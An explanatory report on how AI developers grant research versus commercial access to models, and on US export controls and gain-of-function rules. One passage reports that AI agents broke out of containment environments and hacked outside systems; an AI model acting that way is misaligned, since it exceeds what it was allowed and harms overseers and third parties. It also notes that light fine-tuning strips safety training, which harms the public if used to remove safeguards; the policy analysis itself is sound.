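# Research access and commercial use in AI model release policy

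## What it means to release a model for research only

After training a model, an AI developer has to decide who may use it and in what form. Developers often give researchers access to a model that they withhold from the public or from paying customers, or to a version with fewer safeguards. Governments make similar distinctions for weapons technology, dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA. In each case, someone has to decide who counts as a bona fide researcher, meaning a person whose claim to be doing genuine research satisfies the applicable rules. The proof required varies considerably between sets of rules.

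### Three routes out of the laboratory

A developer's control over a released model depends mostly on who holds its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may download. Most research access takes one of three forms: downloadable weights, hosted access, or hosted access to a model that refuses fewer requests.

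Researchers can do the most with a model they can download. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, and a hospital or university can keep sensitive data on its own machines. But the developer loses nearly all control once it uploads the weights. Before the upload, it can filter the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, test it and write a licence. Afterwards, it can ask hosting sites to take copies down and try to enforce the licence. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, see what people do with them, or push a fix to every user as the host of a closed model can.

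Users can also easily remove the refusals trained into a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint effort of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, reviews evidence that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training. Fine-tuning (further training) with as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. Leaving the hazardous material out of the training data works better because nobody can recover knowledge the model never learned, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

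A developer can also send weights only to approved applicants. This controls who gets the first copies, but not what happens to them afterward. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023 after the company distributed them on research-only terms.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's or a partner's servers and the user gets a login. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) divides the available controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from getting around the use controls by altering or rebuilding the model. Both are necessary, because a rule against some use does little if the user can retrain the model to ignore it. A host can log requests, cap their number, block users who break the rules, change the rules later, and withdraw a capability found to be dangerous. Hosts cap requests partly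 because a determined user can still train an imitation on the model's answers.

Researchers lose depth of access to the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that access to models often limits their work, and that the access they need varies greatly by field. They propose a dedicated research API that gives each project the minimum access it needs. Shevlane suggested that researchers could instead upload an analysis tool for the developer to run on the private model, with the developer returning only the results.

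Hosting also makes the third arrangement possible, a version of the model that refuses less. A request for a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from an engineer checking a patch, so a refusal that stops one also stops the other. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers get, includes a scheme that would open exploit generation and similar dual-use abilities (those useful for both legitimate and harmful ends) to a large number of vetted security researchers, with technical systems to manage and monitor their access. OpenAI's verified access for cybersecurity work follows the same reasoning. The developer can still log use and cut off access, but because the model refuses less, safety depends more on vetting users well.

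Permission to use a model for research does not guarantee that a researcher can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, meaning what a developer makes available and to whom, from access, which also includes the resources and skills people need to use it. For example, the minimum hardware requirement for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills whose weights came out in August 2026, is 217 GB, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). An academic without that hardware may have permission to use the model but little ability to run it.

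### Research or commercial, trusted or untrusted

A research-only licence allows use of a model for research and forbids commercial use. This restriction protects the developer's revenue or limits its liability, and often isn't a safety measure, although it sounds like one. Restricting access to trusted users is a separate policy, meant to limit harm. People confuse the two because both seem to separate professors from everyone else.

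In June 2026 the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. A company whose business is running infrastructure is a commercial user under any research-only licence, yet such companies were among the few users that both the developer and the government trusted with the model.

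Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives this wording. The order applied to a French professor at an American university with no commercial aims, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

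A single licence sometimes sets both commercial and safety conditions. The GLM-5.3 licence allows commercial use and requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). This may be a sensible way to supervise the largest resellers, but it doesn't stop a small criminal group from downloading the weights and using them without a review.

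### Six eligibility tests

An eligibility test is the fact a rule uses to decide who gets research access. Six such tests recur in AI and other fields, and each misses something relevant.

| Test | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the applicant is a real, traceable person, so that a ban holds | What that person intends |
| Nationality | Whether the applicant is a citizen of a country under restriction | Whether the person or the work is dangerous |
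| Institution | Whether an organisation with a reputation to lose vouches for the applicant | What one member does privately, or whether an independent researcher is any good |
| Purpose | Whether the stated aim falls within the permitted uses | Whether the statement is true |
| Project | Whether a defined piece of work is hazardous, whoever does it | What the applicant does outside the plan |
| Publication | Whether the results are meant for everybody | Whether everybody ought to have them |

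Most serious schemes combine several tests. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes trusted research environments, secure systems in which scientists could train AI on sensitive biological data. The operators would verify identities, approve both the researcher and the institution, and sign agreements that limit use to public-interest projects and rule out malicious aims. They would then use logs and automated risk scores to look for unexpected behaviour. Checks like these are especially important for purpose, because an application form shows only what the applicant claims.

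Verification may be limited in practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that customer checks are inconsistent among cloud providers and that no binding regime requires verification for access to models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends tying access to verified users and purposes, but acknowledges that people can get round access controls and that human review may become perfunctory. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of plausible projects in a row are likely to read the next one less closely.

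### Five forms of leakage

Leakage occurs when a model or its abilities move from a research channel to a use outside the channel's terms. It takes five forms, which need different defences.

Copying means that someone obtains the weights without the developer's consent. In 2022 Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Copying also includes outright theft, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known confirmed public case as of December 2025. Onward sharing means that a legitimate recipient passes the files or the login to someone the developer never approved. Hosting is a strong defence against copying. It also gives some protection against sharing, because the developer can at least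 notice when several people seem to be using one account.

An approved user can misuse a model through their own account without the model escaping, and only monitoring has much chance of catching this. Commercial use is a milder problem, in which a researcher or an employer builds a product on a model licensed for study. This usually costs the developer revenue rather than harming the public, although the product may also expose a great many people to a poorly tested model.

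The last form is a model acting outside its test. Researchers now study agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers had all disclosed cases in which agents broke out of the environments built to contain them and hacked into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). None of the six eligibility tests helps here, because they examine people and their plans, and the researcher in such a case may have been entirely genuine.

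### From GPT-2 to tiered access

The practice has a short history that starts with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs but now looks harmless. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers among the weights), because it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released the larger models in order of size, ending with 1.5 billion parameters in November, and looked for misuse between releases but found little.

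Four research partners got early access to OpenAI's larger models: Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI's standard agreement combined commercial and protective terms. It allowed only uses approved for that partner and barred commercial use and any transfer to third parties. Partners had to send a progress update every four weeks and give OpenAI 30 days to review a manuscript before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

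The Middlebury group retrained GPT-2 on the manifestos of mass shooters, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State and other extremist texts to find out whether such groups could mass-produce propaganda. Any content filter would have flagged this work. In a server log it would look just like the misuse the group was studying, and only the partner's name and the approved project distinguished the two.

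A weakness of staged release was that other people could build the same model. A student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University each replicated GPT-2 during the nine months of its staged release. The Munich student decided not to publish after talking with researchers, while the Brown group published a similar model, in part to show that replication was feasible.

Shevlane's 2022 chapter criticizes "selective disclosure," in which a developer chooses which files to release but has no control over them afterward. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, and the smaller versions were less risky mainly because they were worse at everything. Shevlane argues that withholding information works for facts, since an owner can share some and keep others, but not for tools, since a user knows either too little to run the software or enough to run it for any purpose. The alternative is structured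 access, in which people use the model through controlled interactions without possessing it. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API from 2020.

The usual objection is that this concentrates power in the companies that own the servers. Shevlane replies that free distribution lets each person use the technology but gives nobody a say in the common rules, and that governments or civil society bodies could set the terms of access. Others would take the choice of who gets access away from developers altogether. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering report. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators run access tiers based on the user's purpose. Government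 involvement does not by itself make the choice accountable, however. RUSI points out that a US executive order of June 2026 envisages a voluntary preview giving the government access to new models before any other partner, but the capability threshold above which it applies is classified.

Tiered access, which gives different groups different models or safeguards depending on how thoroughly the developer has vetted them, is now standard for the strongest cyber models. OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, also used it briefly for GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but gave only trusted partners access at first, because the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. It released the weights publicly on 28 August, which gave defenders with early access a two-week head start. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had taken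 nine months.

According to RUSI, the field still has no shared standard. Each company sets its own tiers, and some of the security researchers in those tiers say they don't understand what kind of access they have.

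## US export controls and the exclusion for published research

US export law, by contrast, has had a definition of research for decades. It depends on whether the results are open, not on the researcher's employer, qualifications or motives. The definition is in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to control exports of dual-use goods, software and know-how. An exporter first works out whether an item is "subject to the EAR". If so, the exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List. Its entry there, together with the destination, the recipient and the intended use, determines whether the export needs a licence. Many items subject to the regulations don't need one. The results of open research aren't subject to the regulations, so nobody has to apply for a licence to export them.

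### Openness as the test

Under section 734.7 of BIS's *Part 734*, technology or software counts as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. A manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, journal editors or reviewers also counts as published, provided the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it.

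Section 734.8 excludes unpublished technology and software from US export controls if they come out of fundamental research and the work "is intended to be published". Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the field normally publishes and shares widely, and whose researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

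Without these exclusions, many university laboratories would need licences for everyday work, because an export doesn't have to cross a border. Section 734.13 defines "export" to include "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. A release can be a conversation or an inspection of a machine. The export counts as going to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, universities are among the typical users of deemed-export licences, and the rule exempts permanent residents of the United States and people with protected status, such as refugees. The rule also excludes object code, the compiled code that a machine runs.

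Work at a company laboratory can therefore count as fundamental research if the laboratory publishes freely, while a professor's work under a secrecy agreement may not. The exclusion doesn't bar commercial use either, and anyone, including an arms manufacturer, may read the information once it is public. The researchers or their university's export office decide whether the exclusion applies, and nobody verifies their decision beforehand. If they're unsure, they can ask BIS for an opinion. Nationality matters only when the work fails the openness test.

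Under the exclusion, a sponsor may review a manuscript to protect patent rights, if this causes only a temporary delay, or to catch confidential information that the sponsor itself supplied. If the sponsor has a broader right to stop publication, section 734.8 does not cover the results for as long as that right lasts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California tells its staff more simply that the exclusion requires that no sponsor or government approves publication, and that the project has accepted no limits on the citizenship of its team. The regulation is slightly less strict for government-funded work. A project from which the government barred foreign participants can still qualify if the researchers obeyed the bar and are free to publish. The regulation has no such provision for private sponsors, so a company that insists on an all-American team may bring the project under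 export law, even if it did so to avoid that law.

AI developers often attach conditions of this kind to research access. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners let the company block publication on safety grounds, and safety isn't among the permitted reasons for a sponsor's review. A lawyer could argue that a safety veto is neither a "proprietary" nor a "national security" restriction and so fits the definition of fundamental research. But the section separately requires researchers to be free to publish "without restriction". This probably made no practical difference for GPT-2, since little or nothing the partners produced would have needed a licence. It could be a problem for a partner studying whether a model can help design missile parts.

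### One laboratory under three arrangements

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model to design turbine blades for jet engines, a field in which the Control List covers a lot of technology. The group includes a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa.

At first the group plans to post its paper, code and weights online. None of these is subject to the EAR, even during training, because the group intends to publish them. The student can run the training, inspect the weights, discuss the results and take a copy home for the summer. However, the exclusion doesn't cover the research's inputs or equipment. If an engine maker lends the group controlled design files as training data, showing those files to the student is a deemed export, even though the finished model will be public. Sending the laboratory's computer chips abroad also requires the usual check.

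Now suppose the engine maker pays for the project under a contract that keeps the results confidential unless the company agrees to release them. The group is no longer free to publish, so its code, weights and unpublished findings become subject to the EAR, even though the people, the model and the purpose are the same. The university has to classify each item. If the code or weights amount to listed engine technology, releasing them to the student is a deemed export to China and needs a licence. If they don't match any entry, they fall into a residual class called EAR99, which seldom requires a licence. A green card would also remove the need for a deemed export licence, although the student's knowledge and intentions would be the same. If the company later drops the confidentiality clause, the results qualify as fundamental research again.

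In the last version, there is no sponsor, and the professor publishes the paper but keeps the weights private for a spin-off company. Under a note to section 734.8, once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep some results "restricted or proprietary", those results become subject to the EAR. The paper stays free of these controls, so the student can read it, teach from it and rebuild the model from it in Shanghai, but may need a licence to receive the weights they helped to train. Emailing the weights to China, or carrying them there on a laptop, is an ordinary export. Storing them in a foreign data centre isn't an export if the laboratory encrypts them end to end, meets the required security standard and avoids countries under a US arms embargo. Knowingly giving a foreign colleague the password requires the same authorisation as giving them the file.

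It is also unclear whether the deemed-export rule applies to the student in this last case. The rule covers technology and source code, but a file of weights is a list of numbers that only a machine can read. It looks rather like object code, which the laboratory could give to the student without a licence. BIS took the other view in January 2025, when it put some weights on the Control List as technology.

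### The diffusion rule and control 4E091

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, came out in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Control List, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures. It did not control the weights of models below that threshold because they were already stored around the world and foreign developers could supply similar ones.

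Sending controlled weights to any other country would have required a licence. BIS would normally approve licences for 18 partners, including France, Japan and Taiwan, and organisations based there could often use an exception if they met security requirements. It would presume denial for all other countries. BIS justified this strictness by arguing that weights spread easily. A terrorist group that obtained one copy might permanently have all of the model's abilities, and further copies would be hard to stop. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US rules.

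Two exclusions narrowed the entry considerably. It didn't cover published weights, as defined in section 734.7, or closed models weaker than the best published one. The entry applied to a closed model only if training it took at least 10^26 operations and at least P, the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. People could also privately train published weights further without the entry applying, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of P, whichever was larger.

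For instance, if P rose to 4 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a licence, and anyone could add 10^26 operations to a published model and keep the result private. These exclusions applied wherever the published model came from, so a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by posting a better model. BIS accepted this because someone planning an attack would have no reason to steal a closed model when a stronger one was free to download.

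4E091 would almost certainly never have applied to the turbine laboratory, since training on that scale takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Even if it had, the rule waived the deemed-export requirement for employees of organisations headquartered in the United States or a partner country, so a foreign student employed by an American university could have worked with controlled weights on campus. It is less clear whether the waiver covered a student on a foreign scholarship who had no job at the university. The waiver didn't cover taking the weights abroad.

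Nobody ever had to comply with the entry, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS hadn't specifically addressed the controls on weights. A year after the announcement, Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule had still not been rescinded by the middle of the year, but BIS planned to formally rescind it by the end of September.

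Commerce has now repealed the rule, as Gayed (2026) reported on 2 December in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Gayed writes for investors and focuses mainly on chips, so this is weak evidence of what happened to the model weights entry, 4E091, in particular. A repeal of the whole rule would remove that entry too, and BIS had already stopped enforcing it.

The exclusions for published information and fundamental research remain, as do the controls on chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that restored earlier licence requirements for chips and added one for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

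BIS can also impose a licence requirement by notice. According to CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, officials who suspect that an otherwise uncontrolled model might help someone develop a missile can tell the exporter that this particular transfer needs a licence, which they would probably refuse. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the June 2026 order on two Claude models relied partly on a notice power of this kind. A university therefore can't rule out a licence requirement just by checking its weights against a public list. Published weights should be unaffected by these notices because they aren't subject to the regulations.

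When a licence requirement depends on the recipient, an exporter also has to find out who the recipient is, unlike someone who posts technology for the whole world. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know this was another name for China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the US government's list of restricted organisations. Miller & Chevalier report that Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence and faced about $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures.

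### Publishing to everyone, sharing with one colleague

Under the diffusion rule, a developer could have publicly posted the weights of its strongest model without a licence, making them available to anyone, including armies and criminal groups. Oddly, it would have needed a licence to email the same file to one professor in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused. The same contrast applies to any listed technology, so it remains even though the rule is gone.

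A professor in France could often have received the weights under the exception for partner countries, and a foreign employee of an American laboratory could have used them under the deemed-export waiver. Section 734.7 covers a foreign co-author who receives the material ahead of a planned publication. The remaining case is a private transfer abroad with no publication to follow. Controlling such transfers makes some sense, because a secret transfer can give one foreign laboratory an advantage over everyone else, including American researchers who might work on a defence.

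If a developer sends weights only to academics it has vetted and forbids them to pass the files on, the weights aren't published, because further dissemination is restricted, and they remain subject to the EAR. A developer who lets anyone download the same weights has no export obligations. Developers therefore have a small incentive to publish fully, at least for models that might need a licence. If a research-only licence lets anyone download and share the weights and forbids only commercial products, the weights probably do count as published, because the licence limits use rather than dissemination.

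The usual defence of the exclusion is that controlling information everyone already has would be futile and get in the way of legitimate research and public debate. BIS made a fuller case for open weights in 2025. Small independent groups use them to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, small companies have built good translation software on them, and governments can examine them for risks. BIS judged that these benefits outweighed the dangers "for now". It knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations and thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

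The futility argument is strong once the weights are online but weak before then, because the developer can still keep them from spreading. A licence requirement could work at that stage, but the exclusion removes it. BIS's other argument, about costs and benefits, applies before the upload too, but it depends on how dangerous the next open model is, as BIS acknowledged when it promised to keep monitoring the risks.

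The main reply to the defence is that weights are more like a tool than a publication. Someone who reads a paper on software flaws must still find and exploit them, whereas a model can do much of that work itself. Shevlane's objection to selective disclosure rests on the same difference between facts and tools. The regulations already make this distinction for gun files and encryption software. A file for making a gun's frame or receiver stays controlled even on a public website if it is "ready for insertion into a computer numerically controlled machine tool". A printed book of encryption source code isn't subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is, unless it is publicly available and meets some additional requirements.

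Neither precedent fits model weights perfectly. A gun file makes a gun part, whereas most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless, so a ban based on the gun-file rule would have to target models shown by testing to have a dangerous ability. The encryption rule seems the more useful guide. It allows publication under certain conditions, which for weights could include notifying the government before the upload. That would be much less restrictive than requiring a licence, but it would give officials some warning.

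### Whether an answer is an export

When a foreigner prompts a hosted model, the weights stay in the country, which raises the question of whether using the model counts as exporting it. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argued in June 2026 that this is far from clear. Export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet without receiving a copy. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. The diffusion rule added no restrictions on chat applications or APIs. The November 2026 rule addresses remote access, but only to "chips and servers" (BIS, 2026).

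The other possibility is that the model's output is itself the export, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues. The EAR control information needed to develop, produce or use listed items, whether a person or a model wrote it. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military items, similarly cover technical data such as missile guidance designs, which are as dangerous in a model's output as in a stolen document.

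The article's evidence comes from tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a former classifier of military technology. The testers asked public models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without trying to bypass refusals. Every model produced information that was probably controlled under ITAR in at least one category of weapons. Nobody built the items to check the information, so the tests don't show whether it was correct.

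A developer can reasonably point to its public training data when its model repeats a textbook, but a model can also combine scattered facts into a design that appears nowhere in that data. Just Security adds that a reply to one user isn't published, since the public at large never receives it. If that is right, a chatbot's answers aren't published merely because anyone can use it.

Just Security argues that the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model, because the company decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil liability doesn't require intent, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model. The company would then have to classify each answer, which can take an expert hours. It would also have to know the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as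 a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Refusing every question that touches a controlled field would avoid the problem but would make the model useless to many engineers and scientists.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that each output is controlled technology. A 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog sets out difficulties with using this theory to restrict a whole model. An answer is plainly released to the user who receives it, but answers the model hasn't given don't yet exist, and BIS has said that potential access isn't release. On this view, a model that could explain a controlled process exports nothing until it does so. The developer would therefore be protected from liability for merely offering the service, but could still be liable for what the model writes.

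Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance when Just Security's article appeared. The article recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account what foreign models can already provide. For their own foreign employees, who may use stronger models with fewer safeguards, developers could use the technology control plans already established at universities and defence contractors. These plans combine staff screening and training with logs, security measures and regular audits.

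Under the EAR, researchers who test models for dangerous knowledge could argue that the answers they collect arise during fundamental research, but only if they intend to publish them. A responsible tester who gets working instructions for causing serious harm will keep them private, and the withheld material then loses the exclusion. ITAR is stricter. According to a separate article in Lawfare, it requires government authorisation for almost any transfer of controlled technical data to a foreign person, and even an informal discussion with a foreign colleague about how a model might help weaponise anthrax can cause difficulties.

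## Gain-of-function rules that judge the experiment

Planning to publish usually lets a biologist ignore export law, but it doesn't exempt them from the US rules on dangerous pathogens, which depend on what an experiment could produce.

Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Researchers do this to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The work is dual-use because someone could use the results to make a weapon. The altered agent could also escape by accident.

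### From a funding pause to a prohibition

In 2012 two research groups made headlines by giving the H5N1 bird flu virus the ability to spread through the air between ferrets. This prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Also in 2012, the US government issued a policy on oversight of dual-use biology. In 2014 it issued a second policy, on oversight by research institutions, and paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS.

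The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, lifted the pause in December 2017. It added a review for grants that proposed to make viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). A new federal framework for potential pandemic pathogens guided these reviews. The framework focused on pathogens with a high fatality rate. By 2022 an advisory board wanted to widen it, because Covid kills a small share of the people it infects but is extremely contagious. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the board was also discussing software that could identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

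The White House combined the earlier policies into one in May 2024. More studies would need special review, but the rules were narrower than those proposed the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new policy dropped the vague term "gain of function" and referred instead to pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had pushed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get details of the risky work.

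President Trump's Executive Order 14292, of 5 May 2025, brought back the older term and called for a replacement policy. In June, NIH began terminating support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended all other support for such research until the new policy was ready in July 2026.

### Seven outcomes and a second condition

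The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced all earlier policies. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy applies to any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, supplies or the environment.

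Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. First, it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
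- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a loss of agricultural trade. Without this condition, the policy would prohibit a lot of ordinary microbiology. For example, adapting a human virus to infect laboratory mice changes its host range but usually poses little threat to the public.

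The policy sorts research into four classes.

| Class | What it covers | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Work that meets both conditions | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Work that "could potentially" lead to a listed outcome and could have serious consequences for society | Allowed if independent review finds that the work isn't dangerous gain-of-function |
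| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Any life sciences research in a listed country, or by a listed institution or person outside the United States | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Work that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

The first two classes differ mainly in how likely the outcome is. The policy defines "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider "non-trivial", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It doesn't define "substantial risk". A reviewer therefore has to decide, without a number or a worked example, when a non-trivial risk becomes substantial enough to prohibit a project that could otherwise be funded.

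Both classes apply regardless of a scientist's record, university or laboratory, and good intentions don't exempt an experiment that has a substantial risk of a listed outcome. However, under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and other medical countermeasures against its possible harm. This is hard to reconcile with the policy's opening statement that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", and it lets a sympathetic reviewer put a valuable but risky experiment in the fundable class.

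Identity matters only for the international classes, which treat it differently than export law does. A doctoral student from a country of concern can work on a federally funded project at an American university, because the prohibition on individuals of concern applies only to research outside the United States. The same student's access to controlled technology could still be a deemed export. An American professor can't use federal money for life sciences research in a country of concern, even if the project is harmless.

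### Who attests and who checks

Suppose a professor wants a federal grant to study how a bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic. Before applying, the professor must decide whether the project meets either gain-of-function definition and confirm the answer in writing. The university must also attest that someone has evaluated the proposal and that the professor's answer is correct. A designated university official certifies that the application is truthful.

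If the project might meet a definition, the professor does an initial risk-benefit analysis with the university's review entity, a panel of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the agency then wants to fund the project, the professor and the panel write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, and may restrict access to the laboratory or the sharing of information.

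Those papers go to a new independent review body that serves all federal agencies. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 if the review is expedited for an emergency or a national security need. The agency makes the final decision on funding. Once work begins, the university's panel reviews it at least once a year. If at any point the research may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function, the professor has to stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

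Most of the checking therefore starts with a declaration by the applicant, endorsed by the applicant's employer, both of whom want the grant. The funding agency reviews the declarations for proposals it is considering, and the independent body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative declarations each year. Auditing 25% could be a strong deterrent, but the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none.

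The body is independent of any single funding agency but not of the government. Federal agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. One critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked which gap in existing oversight it fills and who chooses its members.

A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. An agency may treat one researcher's violation as the employer's. Researchers can also be penalised for failing to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody had anticipated, so an honest mistake could lead to a loss of funding. This gives universities a strong reason to declare borderline projects or avoid them.

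The rules can also conflict with an exclusion in export law that depends on researchers being free to publish. A mitigation plan may limit what they share, and the policy suggests that journals consider stricter review of such manuscripts. If a team agrees to withhold some findings, those findings could then be subject to export controls.

Much of this still needs detailed instructions. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for guidance. NIH doesn't appear to have issued any since. The research it flagged in 2025 is probably still on hold, because NIH said the pause would continue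 until it had set its own requirements.

### The rules follow federal money

The prohibition covers only federally supported work. A university that receives federal life sciences funding has to evaluate all its life sciences research, whoever pays, and must report privately funded gain-of-function work to its main federal funder every year. But the policy only "strongly encourages" the university to make plans for preventing or stopping that work. A company with no federal funding doesn't have to report anything. The government encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so may affect its eligibility for grants and contracts, but this gives little incentive to a company that wants neither.

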